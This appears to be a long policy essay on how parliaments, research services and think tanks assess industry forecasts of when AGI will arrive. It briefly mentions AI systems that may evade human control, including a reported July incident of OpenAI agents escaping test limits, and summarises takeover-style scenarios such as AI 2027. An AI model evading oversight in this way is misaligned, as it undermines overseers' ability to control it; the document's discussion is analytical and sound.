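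A committee chooses a subject and invites written evidence. Its members then question witnesses in public, agree on a report and send the government their recommendations. By convention, British governments reply within two months, and Canadian committees can ask for a full reply within 120 days. The reply deals mainly with the recommendations, so a committee that describes the pace of AI progress without making a recommendation about it may never learn whether ministers agree.

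### Congress without its technology office

Congress once had a body better suited to the question, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office had its own scientists and engineers and a governing board split equally between the parties. Its studies often took more than a year, and it could conclude that an official promise was unlikely to come true. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on defence against Soviet missiles. Carter concluded that a near-perfect shield, which the Reagan administration was promoting, was too remote a prospect to base policy on.

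When Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, it lost staff with the time and standing to judge which side of a technical dispute had the better evidence. The Government Accountability Office has since rebuilt some of that capacity, but the Congressional Research Service mostly summarises existing research.

The service's catalogue, *Artificial Intelligence: CRS Products* (2026), lists about 75 reports, briefs and videos as of 20 November 2026. Eight titles mention data centres, but none mentions AGI, superintelligence or when either might arrive. The closest is a brief on an executive order about controlling advanced AI. The catalogue leaves out publications that only touch on AI, and the service also answers members in confidential memos, so Congress may have received more on the subject than the catalogue shows. The gap is still strange, because how much electricity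 data centres will need depends partly on how fast AI improves.

Summaries of legislation can also leave out AGI. The law that ordered the Pentagon to create an AI futures committee mentions AGI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the committee's tasks without mentioning it: shaping the Pentagon's advanced AI strategy, analysing the development and effects of "associated technologies" and identifying the resources needed. A member who read only the summary wouldn't know that Congress had asked about AGI.

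The Congressional Research Service comes closer to addressing the pace of progress in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which introduces members to "capability overhang", meaning hidden abilities that developers did not anticipate and that emerge as models grow. This is a fair warning that tests of current models may understate their abilities, but it does not indicate how large the surprises might be or when to expect them.

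Congressional Research Service reports tend to attribute each position in a dispute to unnamed people. For example, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025) cites "other analysts" who object to a "false dichotomy between regulation and innovation" and prefer targeted, flexible rules. This works for disputes about priorities, which members should settle for themselves, but it would work badly for disputes about when AGI will arrive. A member who read that some analysts expect AGI by 2029 and others after 2060 would need to know who the analysts were, how they reached those years and how accurate their earlier forecasts were.

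In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Whether such a programme makes sense depends heavily on whether AGI is five years away or fifty. Congress used to give this kind of question to the Office of Technology Assessment.

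### How the Lords Library handled a disputed risk

The House of Lords Library wrote its briefing on autonomous AI for a short debate on 8 January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron had asked how ministers were responding to a warning from Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, about systems that may evade human control.

The House of Lords Library restored the context of that warning in a briefing. McCallum had gone on to mention "the risk of hype and scaremongering" and said he was not forecasting the plot of a Hollywood film. Peers who read the briefing could see that he was describing something to prepare for rather than making a prediction.

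The Library's staff do not say when advanced AI will arrive. They write that nobody knows how quickly the abilities needed to undermine human control will advance, and that experts disagree about "when, if ever" an AI system actively evading control will become a significant risk. Their main sources include the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, its first Key Update and the AI Security Institute's trends report, then weeks old. Because the briefing draws on these documents, an official who has already read them shouldn't count it as a further opinion.

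The footnotes are weaker on timing. The Library cites an October 2023 Government Office for Science paper for the statement that nobody knows how fast these abilities will advance. The best model then had a time horizon of about four minutes, and by the end of 2025 the best model's was about five hours. The statement was probably still true, but a paper that old can't show whether the uncertainty had narrowed. The sentence about disagreement among experts has no reference.

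The Library writes that there is "debate" about whether superintelligent AI could threaten human existence, and cites two opinion articles. One, from October 2025, is by Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. The other, from July 2023, is by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who works at Google, and co-authors. Two articles can show that people disagree, but not how many researchers hold each view. A survey such as the one by AI Impacts would have given peers a better idea of that.

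Research services also borrow from one another. The Library's definition of AI comes from a December 2023 explainer by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, whose key points begin with the statement that AI "is developing at a rapid pace". In an earlier briefing, the House of Lords Library (2023) took its definition of AGI from the House of Commons Library, which had drawn on research from Stanford University and elsewhere. Definitions remain fairly reliable when copied this way, but statements about pace become outdated, because "rapid" means a very different speed in 2026 than it did in 2023.

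### European researchers who take a side

The European Parliament's researchers are readier to weigh the evidence, which makes their work more useful and also easier to prove wrong.

Kemp (2025), in *What if generative AI is reaching its limits?*, sorts opinion on generative AI into "GenAI-optimists" and "GenAI-pessimists". The optimists expect more data, more computing power and outside checks on a model's output to fix its errors. The pessimists reply that fixes are arriving more slowly, which suggests that the approach is close to its limits. Kemp leans towards the pessimists. He explains that a generative model learns statistical relationships between fragments of text or images, so it can treat noise in its training data as a real pattern and give bizarre answers about anything unfamiliar. He adds that nobody can tell why a model gave an answer by inspecting its billions of parameters.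 He writes that more scale "does not appear to eliminate these problems".

Kemp therefore wants the EU to spend more on alternatives, including systems that combine learned patterns with explicit logical rules and systems that learn a compact model of their surroundings. The House of Lords committee recommended a similar hedge in 2018. The boundary is less clear than Kemp's categories imply, though, because two of his examples, DreamerV3 and DeepMind's MuZero, are themselves deep neural networks.

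Kemp gives no date for AGI and does not measure the slowdown. Within three months of the note's publication in November 2025, the longest measured time horizon had more than doubled. This doesn't refute his point about reliability, since the newer model still failed some short tasks. But a member of the European Parliament who read the note as a forecast that progress would stall would have been proved wrong within a few months. Kemp's argument is a method claim, like Lighthill's and JASON's, and deserves the same suspicion.

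Pape (2026), in *The debate on AI and jobs*, lists recent headlines, including one that AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks in large American technology companies within 12 to 18 months. She points out that firms which build and sell AI have an interest in highlighting its benefits, then cites economists who expect modest effects. She concludes that generative AI will most likely transform jobs profoundly without destroying them on a large scale.

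That may well be right, but the economists' figures support the argument less than they seem to. One of them, a 2024 estimate that AI will raise productivity by 0.66% over ten years, is based on the tasks that AI seemed able to help with and the time it saved on them. If AI could do most office work by 2028, those inputs would be wrong and so would the result. The estimate is evidence about the effects of AI roughly as it was in 2024, not the future AI that the headline is about.

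Pape also cites 2026 research projecting gains ranging from 1–2% to 2–2.5%, but does not specify whether these are yearly. If they are, growth of 2% a year would compound to about 22% over a decade, about 33 times the 2024 estimate. If they are totals, the two sets of economists differ by a factor of only about 1.5 to 4. An official comparing the company forecast with the economists' estimates needs to know whether the gains are yearly or total.

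Pape handles present-day evidence better. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 fell 16% in relative terms between late 2022 and September 2025, which looks like an early effect of AI. She also cites research showing that entry-level hiring was already falling steeply before generative AI arrived, and a 2026 analysis of European hiring that found no steeper decline in the occupations most exposed to AI. Readers can see what each study measured and why the question remains open. She includes an estimate that existing technology could in theory automate 58% of European working hours, but warns that it does not predict adoption or job losses.

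Unlike most statements about AGI, the 12-to-18-month claim can be checked soon. Pape published in July 2026, so the period ends by January 2028. A research service could keep a list of such claims, with their exact wording and expiry dates, and report to members on how accurate each speaker had been. The work would be neutral and would not need a laboratory.

### Dates that reach the chamber without a source

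Members whose research service gives them no date for advanced AI hear dates from other sources. Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026) records that Lord Fairfax, opening the January debate, called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and thanked ControlAI for its support in preparing his speech. ControlAI was also one of the groups whose views the Library had summarised for the other peers.

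He ended the speech by saying he feared there might be "only, say, five years" in which to protect people from superintelligence, according to Hansard. Less than four weeks later, according to Parallel Parliament, Lord Ranger gave the Lords his range of 2040 to 2045 for AGI, which he equated with "the singularity". The singularity usually means the point at which AI improves itself beyond human understanding or control, a far more demanding threshold than human-level performance. The two peers may not have contradicted each other, since the first was describing the time left to act and the second an arrival date. Neither named a study in those remarks, and the Library's briefing contained no figure that a listener could have used to judge their claims.

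By July the predicted dates had moved closer to those given by industry executives. Fortune (2026) described London lawmakers who felt like frogs in slowly heating water, and wrote that AGI "could be as little as three years away". The lawmakers' campaign, which Baroness Berger leads through ControlAI, is a sign of concern in Parliament, but it is not evidence that AGI could arrive as early as 2029.

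Members can also ask a minister directly. On 21 January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, answered a written question about AGI safety by saying that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI but that its possibility "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament. No later event could prove that answer wrong, but the question had asked about safety measures, not timing, so Narayan had no need to be more specific. A better question would have asked which arrival dates his department uses for planning and what probability it gives them.

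### Two inquiries, in London and Ottawa

Committees can make a person explain a claim and then ask follow-up questions, which no research service can do. Two inquiries from 2025 and 2026 show how much depends on the subject the committee picks and the people it invites.

The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) opened on 14 April with two academics, the machine-learning professor Neil Lawrence and the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall. The chair began with the race to build the most advanced systems. The committee held its final session on 8 July with three ministers, including Narayan. Members asked 237 questions in total, 43 of them in that session.

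It makes sense to hear researchers first and ministers last, because members can then ask the government whether it accepts what the researchers told them. But the two sessions were 85 days apart, and the evidence became less current in that time. If time horizons double every four months, they grew by about 60% between the sessions, and if they double every 89 days, they almost doubled.

In Canada, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2026) worked over a longer period. It adopted a motion on 17 September 2025 to study the challenges of AI and its regulation, and was still taking evidence 131 days later, on 26 January 2026. If horizons doubled every four months, they would have more than doubled in that time. The witness for the first hour on 26 January was Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder and executive director of the non-profit AI Governance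 and Safety Canada.

The British inquiry was about work and business, and the Canadian one was held by a committee responsible for privacy and ethics. Neither committee set out to establish when AGI will arrive. In inquiries like these, arrival dates tend to come up as background to other questions, so members have little reason to test them. Witnesses also don't have to provide measurements. An academic can explain why researchers disagree, the head of an advocacy group comes to make a case, and a minister has a policy to defend.

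Members can also miss a chance to test a claim because of how they phrase a question. When Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights introduced Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, it quoted Stephen Hawking's remark that AI "would take off on its own" and asked what the implications would "therefore" be for the human race. This invited Yampolskiy to describe the consequences of a take-off without first defending the claim that one will happen. The committee could have tested that claim by asking what he had seen that made a take-off likely, and by when.

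Cross-examination could help most with company heads. A committee questioning Hassabis could ask which definition of AGI he was using, what probability he gave to 2029, and why his estimate had gone from five to ten years in January to two to three by October. It could also ask what internal results had changed his mind and whether an outside body could see them. If he declined to answer the last question, members would still learn how much of the estimate they had to take on trust.

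Committees depend on others for measurements. On 4 September 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) to ask for an update after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July. The committee described the escape as "widely reported", so it was relying largely on public reporting. Eight months earlier, peers had read in the Library's briefing that experts agreed AI systems could not currently undermine human control. The escape did not show that AI systems could defeat human oversight in general, but it gave the committee good reason to ask whether the briefing's statement still held.

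The committee wrote to the right person, since the AI Security Institute is part of the government and can run tests that a committee can't. To check the dates executives give for advanced AI, a committee could recommend that ministers publish the institute's results on automated AI research every six months, using tasks fixed in advance. The government would then have to accept or reject the recommendation in writing.

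## Think tanks between the companies and officials

A committee can question the head of an AI company, but its members usually need help working out what the answers would mean for policy, and think tanks supply much of that help. When an executive gives a date for AGI, a think tank can describe it as events that officials can picture, bring officials together to discuss it, or draft law in case it proves right. It can also test the date against other evidence, which is the only one of these activities that helps officials judge whether the date is right.

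### AI 2027, a company date turned into a story

The best-known think-tank interpretation of industry timelines is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. It starts from the fact that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and describes what that might look like. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly.

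The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming and then AI research during 2027, and its systems soon far surpass people. The developers slow down in one ending and race on in the other.

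*AI 2027* puts events in order and shows which decisions would fall to governments, which tells a minister more about what to prepare for than the claim "AGI within five years" does. Its detail also makes it less likely to come true as written, a trade-off that Eli Lifland, another of the authors, accepted in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said the dates had matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, 2027 was the authors' most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. They didn't add a note explaining this to the introduction until November 2025, and by then many readers had taken the title as the date by which the authors expected AGI.

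Vice President JD Vance very probably read *AI 2027*. He told *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on", according to the transcript quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critic's exchange with readers on the forum LessWrong. Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo that month in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Vance didn't give a title, and Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* article, says only that he seemed to mean *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI were slipping out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. His answer doesn't show whether he believed the paper's dates.

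### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since. The table gives the two main forecasters' median dates for the automated coder and for the superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
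| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Antena 3 reported the first of these revisions under a headline saying the end would come later, but within months the forecasts were moving earlier again.

Part of the April change came from METR's faster trend and part from judgment. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% success, but he cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated doubling time of four months, so roughly a third of the shift in his median rested on his judgment rather than on a measurement. In August, the team conceded in the *Q2.5 2026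 Timelines Update* that using time horizons this way had "huge weaknesses", and added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also checked the scenario against events, which few think tanks do with their own forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario places the take-off in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 moves it to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July 2026 they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, which would move the take-off to between August 2027 and the end of 2028.

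The November revision, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), was much larger and relied mainly on METR's November study of Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

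The team concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They estimated a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Among runs of their model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

These methods agree partly because they share inputs. Several depend on METR's estimate, and others use Anthropic's own figures for automation or staff reports of how much AI helps them. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up across that range, AI alone could be making progress 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast. When an observation is this uncertain and a model gave it less than a 4% chance, an official should move only part of the way towards it.

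In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the revision, TheZvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought the change was in the right direction but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Officials also have to keep up with revised forecasts, because testimony can be out of date within weeks. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that he would guess "about 50% chance by end of 2028" for automated AI research, as he recorded in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026). Six weeks later, he thought it would probably happen by the end of 2027.

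The group's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), could be mistaken for a forecast. Published in July 2026, it describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040, and it presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo defends the method in an interview with Lawfare, arguing that many plans prove unworkable when someone traces their consequences step by step. That is a good reason for an official to read a scenario even if its date seems wrong.

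### How RAND Europe reached 2030 to 2040

In 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, told a budget conference that AI might approach human reasoning the following year, not around 2050 as officials had once thought. Researchers at RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, examined claims like this for European policymakers in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025). The report defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. It concluded that AGI "could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040", with a "non-trivial chance" that it comes sooner.

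They reviewed about 300 publications between July and November 2025, in three steps. They first described what current systems could do, noting that models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had won gold medals in mathematics, while Anthropic's Claude couldn't reliably run a small vending-machine business. They then compared existing forecasts, relying heavily on a 2025 synthesis by Benjamin Todd and a 2023 review by Epoch AI.

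| Forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, late 2024 | 2027 | 2031 |
| Samotsvety, a group of expert forecasters | Late 2020s | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Early 2030s | 2040s |
| Epoch AI's summary of people's judgments | 2030 | Mid-2040s |
| Epoch AI's summary of quantitative models | Shortly before 2050 | 2080–2090 |

(The last two rows are for transformative AI.)

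Todd's synthesis also includes company leaders, who expected AGI in roughly two to five years. Negele and colleagues warn that these leaders have incentives to give early dates, but add that the leaders can see upcoming models and were fairly accurate about past jumps in capability. Their report therefore examines the executives' claims and also uses them as evidence.

The third step was to look for anything that might stop progress before AGI. Training data was growing 3.6-fold a year and computing power fivefold. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, equivalent to another 2.8-fold increase a year. Multiplying five by 2.8 gives 14, close to the reported 15-fold yearly growth in "effective compute".

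They examined possible limits on each input and found no "single, robust bottleneck", though they expected growth in computing power to slow somewhat. Developers had used most of the good text on the internet, but models could now learn from their own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. Data centres might need 68 gigawatts of power worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity, but companies were reviving nuclear plants and running mobile gas generators.

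This check is the most useful part of the report for an official, because executives rarely list what could prove their claims wrong. But several weaker limits could together stop progress. If data, computing power and algorithms each had an independent 80% chance of improving fast enough, the chance that all three would do so would be only 51%. The absence of an obstacle also doesn't show how far away AGI is.

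No formula connects the three steps to the window. The window closely resembles Todd's own conclusion in 2025 that AGI was a live possibility in three to 15 years, or from 2028 to 2040. It also does not show where most of the probability lies. If the chance rises steadily between the years Epoch AI gives, its summary of judgments implies only about a 16% chance of arrival in the 2030s, less than the 25% chance before then. The summary of models implies about a 10% chance in the 2030s.

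The education ministry needs to know the chance of arrival by 2035, when its teacher-training plan ends. The same calculation, using 2023 forecasts of transformative AI, gives about 33% from the judgments and 13% from the models. These figures are rough, but they are more useful to the ministry than the window. The ministry should also allow for newer data. Negele and colleagues expected AI to manage month-long software tasks by 2031, but METR's February 2026 result implies 2028 at the same pace.

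The paper claims only that early AGI is plausible enough for European policymakers to take seriously. It recommends that the president of the European Commission order a report on how to prepare, modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. The evidence is strong enough to support this recommendation, since the report would cost little and be useful even if AGI came in 2050.

### The case for discounting early dates

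Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, advise governments not to plan around the sudden arrival of superintelligence. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology.

Negele and colleagues treat this as one side of a recurring dispute among economists. They cite Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects AI to add a total of 1.1 to 1.6% to GDP over ten years, and others who expect growth of well over 10% a year. Growth at that rate would make an economy at least 2.6 times as large after a decade.

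Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how soon AI will affect the economy, not how soon it will be capable, so fast progress on tests doesn't refute it. Early evidence from offices partly supports their argument. Some surveys of AI agents found higher productivity, while others found a negligible effect, partly because company data was disorganised. A ministry planning for classrooms could reasonably add several years to any predicted date for AGI to allow time for procurement, training and gaining teachers' trust.

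The argument is weaker for AI research itself. An AI company can adopt its own tools in a day, and Negele and colleagues point out that its experiments already produce records a computer can read and results that are easy to score. If AI research speeds up inside a few companies, slow adoption in schools and hospitals won't prevent it. *se gyges response to ai 2027* disputes the assumed speedup, arguing that nobody knows how much a somewhat better coding model speeds up research. METR's estimate for Anthropic is the first serious attempt to measure this from inside a company, but it is too uncertain to settle the dispute.

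Other sceptics' comments were less useful to officials. Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction", according to Antena 3, but that description fits any scenario, and the remark gave no alternative date. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said that many people had moved their forecasts later because AI's performance was so uneven, and that the "enormous inertia" of the real world would delay a complete change in society. By spring 2026, the AI Futures Project, at least, had moved its forecasts earlier again. Murray's point about inertia still holds, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

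### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a workshop with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

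*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how the organisers chose what to discuss. They combined five rates of AI progress to 2030, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers to get 30 possible futures. They picked five, favouring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them. Three of the five involve superintelligence by 2030.

The organisers left out futures in which AI reaches human level by 2030 and stays there for some time, because they expected superintelligence to follow almost at once. That prediction is disputed, and Narayanan and Kapoor would certainly reject it. The organisers therefore also left out a future in which AI is as good as a teacher but people are still in charge, which might be the one where an education ministry has the most to decide.

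Cass-Beggs and da Mota's "overarching finding" is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, possibly including AGI or superintelligence in the next five years. But participants received that range beforehand in a background paper, so the workshop didn't establish that possibility. The report advises caution about companies' dates because companies may exaggerate, but notes that whistleblowers, prediction markets and independent observers find similar dates plausible.

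Acting can be justified even if those dates are unlikely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that having no plan would be irresponsible even if the chance within five years were only 5%. This is persuasive for cheap precautions against a catastrophe, but not for all precautions. The education ministry's £5 million retraining plan, for instance, was worth funding only if the chance was above 10%.

The Network for Strategic Analysis' *what security benefits or risks should the government of canada consider* soon repeated the finding without the words "the possibility of", reporting that the exercise "concluded governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years". A reader could easily think that Canadian officials had forecast AGI by about 2030.

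The workshop brought intelligence officials and people from the industry together for a day, which a published report cannot do. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight unit, led two of the discussion groups. In February 2026 the unit published four AI scenarios of its own in *Foresight on AI*, which presents them as tools for questioning assumptions, not as predictions.

### Writing AGI into law

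Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says it "helped shape both House and Senate versions" of Section 1535, the part of the defence act that ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI. The final text combined Section 235 of the House bill with Section 1626 of the Senate bill.

The group also says it helped Section 1533, on assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, survive negotiations between the two chambers. Its account supports a role in drafting Section 1535, but not in getting it through those negotiations. Advocacy groups have good reason to claim credit for a law, so the account needs confirmation from congressional staff or early drafts.

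A law like this doesn't need a date for AGI. If AGI is decades away, some senior Pentagon officials will have spent time on a report. If it is near, the report could be valuable. But the group claims that the country "will be prepared for the AGI moment," which is far more than a committee can deliver. The act's mention of AGI also doesn't show that Congress thinks AGI is near, because people who already wanted the government to prepare for it helped write the text.

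The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, examined an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to "pace" the most advanced AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but it was less clear to them how much this would speed up AI capabilities. They then required each of their proposals to cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research proved unlikely. Officials can use such proposals without first deciding which forecast of advanced AI's arrival is right.

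### Old figures and shared footnotes

Think tanks add least when they repeat other organizations' measurements. Fist and colleagues write that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software and every five months in cyber security. The cyber security figure is close to AISI's estimate from February 2026, but the software figure is close to METR's long-run trend, not its faster recent one. Officials who need these numbers are better off getting them from METR and AISI.

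Several think tanks can seem to confirm an early date independently when they are using the same evidence. For the companies' dates, the European and Canadian reports both cite Sam Altman, CNBC Television and the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Both also cite Metaculus, METR's time horizons and *AI 2027*, which itself began with the company heads' predictions. An official who reads the two reports and *AI 2027* will find the same claims in each, along with a useful account of what might follow if they are true. The official could discover the overlap by comparing footnotes, which would take an afternoon and no technical training.

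## How far the independent assessments differ from the executives

Many of the think tanks' footnotes lead back to a few company heads. Each has described a different event, though journalists tend to quote their dates side by side as if they were all predicting the same one. The claims by Huang, Musk and LeCun in the table come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that records prominent predictions and grades them once they fall due.

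| Who | Stated | What will arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 |
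| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 2024 | AI that passes every human test | 2029 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | 2024 | Human-level AI | About a decade away |

OpenAI's date is a goal for its own staff, and the company says it is "making strong progress" towards it, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The goal is narrower than AGI, since a system could be excellent at AI research and still be unable to run a classroom. Amodei made his claim at Davos, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. The claim is nearly two years old, so an official should ask him for a current date before citing it. Musk's date has already passed.

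LeCun gave the latest arrival date of the six, but his estimate of a decade from 2024 is 2034, 16 years before the LEAP experts' median of 2050. This comparison is fair only if he meant that human-level AI would probably take about ten years. If he meant at least ten, he and the experts may agree.

### Hassabis's date since January 2025

Hassabis said in October that he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to Tom's Guide. His forecast did move nearer in 2026, but not over the whole period since January 2025.

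| When he spoke | What he said | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| Later in 2025 | Perhaps a 50% chance in five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| May 2026 | About 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

The middle of the range Hassabis gave in January 2025 was January 2029 (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*), and the middle of his October 2026 range is spring 2029 (Yeniçağ, *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*). His date has barely moved in 21 months, though for part of that time he gave a date several years later. An official who had followed only his 2026 statements would think the evidence pointed to earlier and earlier dates. According to The Decoder, Hassabis has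 also said that his view hasn't changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years.

It isn't clear what changed Hassabis's mind during 2026. In January he thought AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, and said getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). Tom's Guide attributes his growing confidence partly to agents that carry out long tasks with tools. Those agents are real progress, but they don't show that anyone has solved continuous learning. A parliamentary committee could ask him whether Google has solved it.

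### The independent sources side by side

Most of the independent sources give no date at all, including some that have found faster progress. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but that finding does not establish when AGI will arrive.

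| Source | Most recent | Date for AGI or a similar milestone |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | None |
| OECD scenarios | February 2026 | None |
| UN panel | July 2026 | None |
| Government Office for Science | June 2026 | None, though three of five scenarios include AGI by 2030 |
| METR | November 2026 | None |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | None |
| AISI | November 2026 | None, though AI could greatly speed up AI research from 2027 |
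| CAISI | April 2026 | None |
| US intelligence agencies | March 2026 | None |
| Congressional Research Service | November 2026 | None |
| House of Lords Library | January 2026 | None |
| RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations | 2025 | "Plausibly" 2030–2040 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | 2047 for all tasks, 2116 for all occupations |
| LEAP experts | May 2026 | 2050 if AGI comes before 2100, otherwise about 2057 |
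| Metaculus | July 2026 | 2030 or 2032, in two conflicting copies |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 2027, for a superhuman AI researcher |

Eleven of the 16 independent assessments take no position on when advanced AI will arrive, and the other five give dates ranging from 2027 to well after 2050, so as a group they don't contradict the executives.

### Dividing the gap between Hassabis and the LEAP experts

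Hassabis's latest date is 2029 and the LEAP experts' median is 2050, an apparent gap of 21 years. Some of the differences between the two forecasts widen that gap and others narrow it.

| Difference | Effect on the gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP assumes AGI arrives before 2100 | Adds 7 years, making it 28 | Calculation |
| Hassabis gives no probability | Removes nothing if he means 50%, about 15 years if 25%, about 24 if 10% | Calculation, but only he can supply the probability |
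| The experts answered five months earlier | Removes perhaps one to three years | Judgment |
| The definitions differ | Probably adds some years | Judgment |
| Hassabis may be assuming no slowdown | Removes some years | Judgment |

The effects overlap, so they don't add up to an exact total.

The largest uncertainty is how likely Hassabis thinks AGI is within "two to three years". If he means a 50% chance by 2029, the LEAP experts give the same probability by about 2057, 28 years later. If he means 25%, their date is about 2042, and if he means 10%, it is about 2033, only four years later. The 2042 and 2033 dates assume that the experts' probability rises steadily from zero in spring 2026 to 20% by 2039, and then to 40% by 2050. In 2025 Hassabis gave a probability of about 50%, which suggests the wider gap.

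The age of the statements matters less. Hassabis's date moved about a year earlier between May and October. Over roughly the same period, Kokotajlo's date for a superhuman AI researcher moved about one year earlier and Lifland's about three. The LEAP experts usually change their minds more slowly, so a new survey might narrow the gap by only a year or so.

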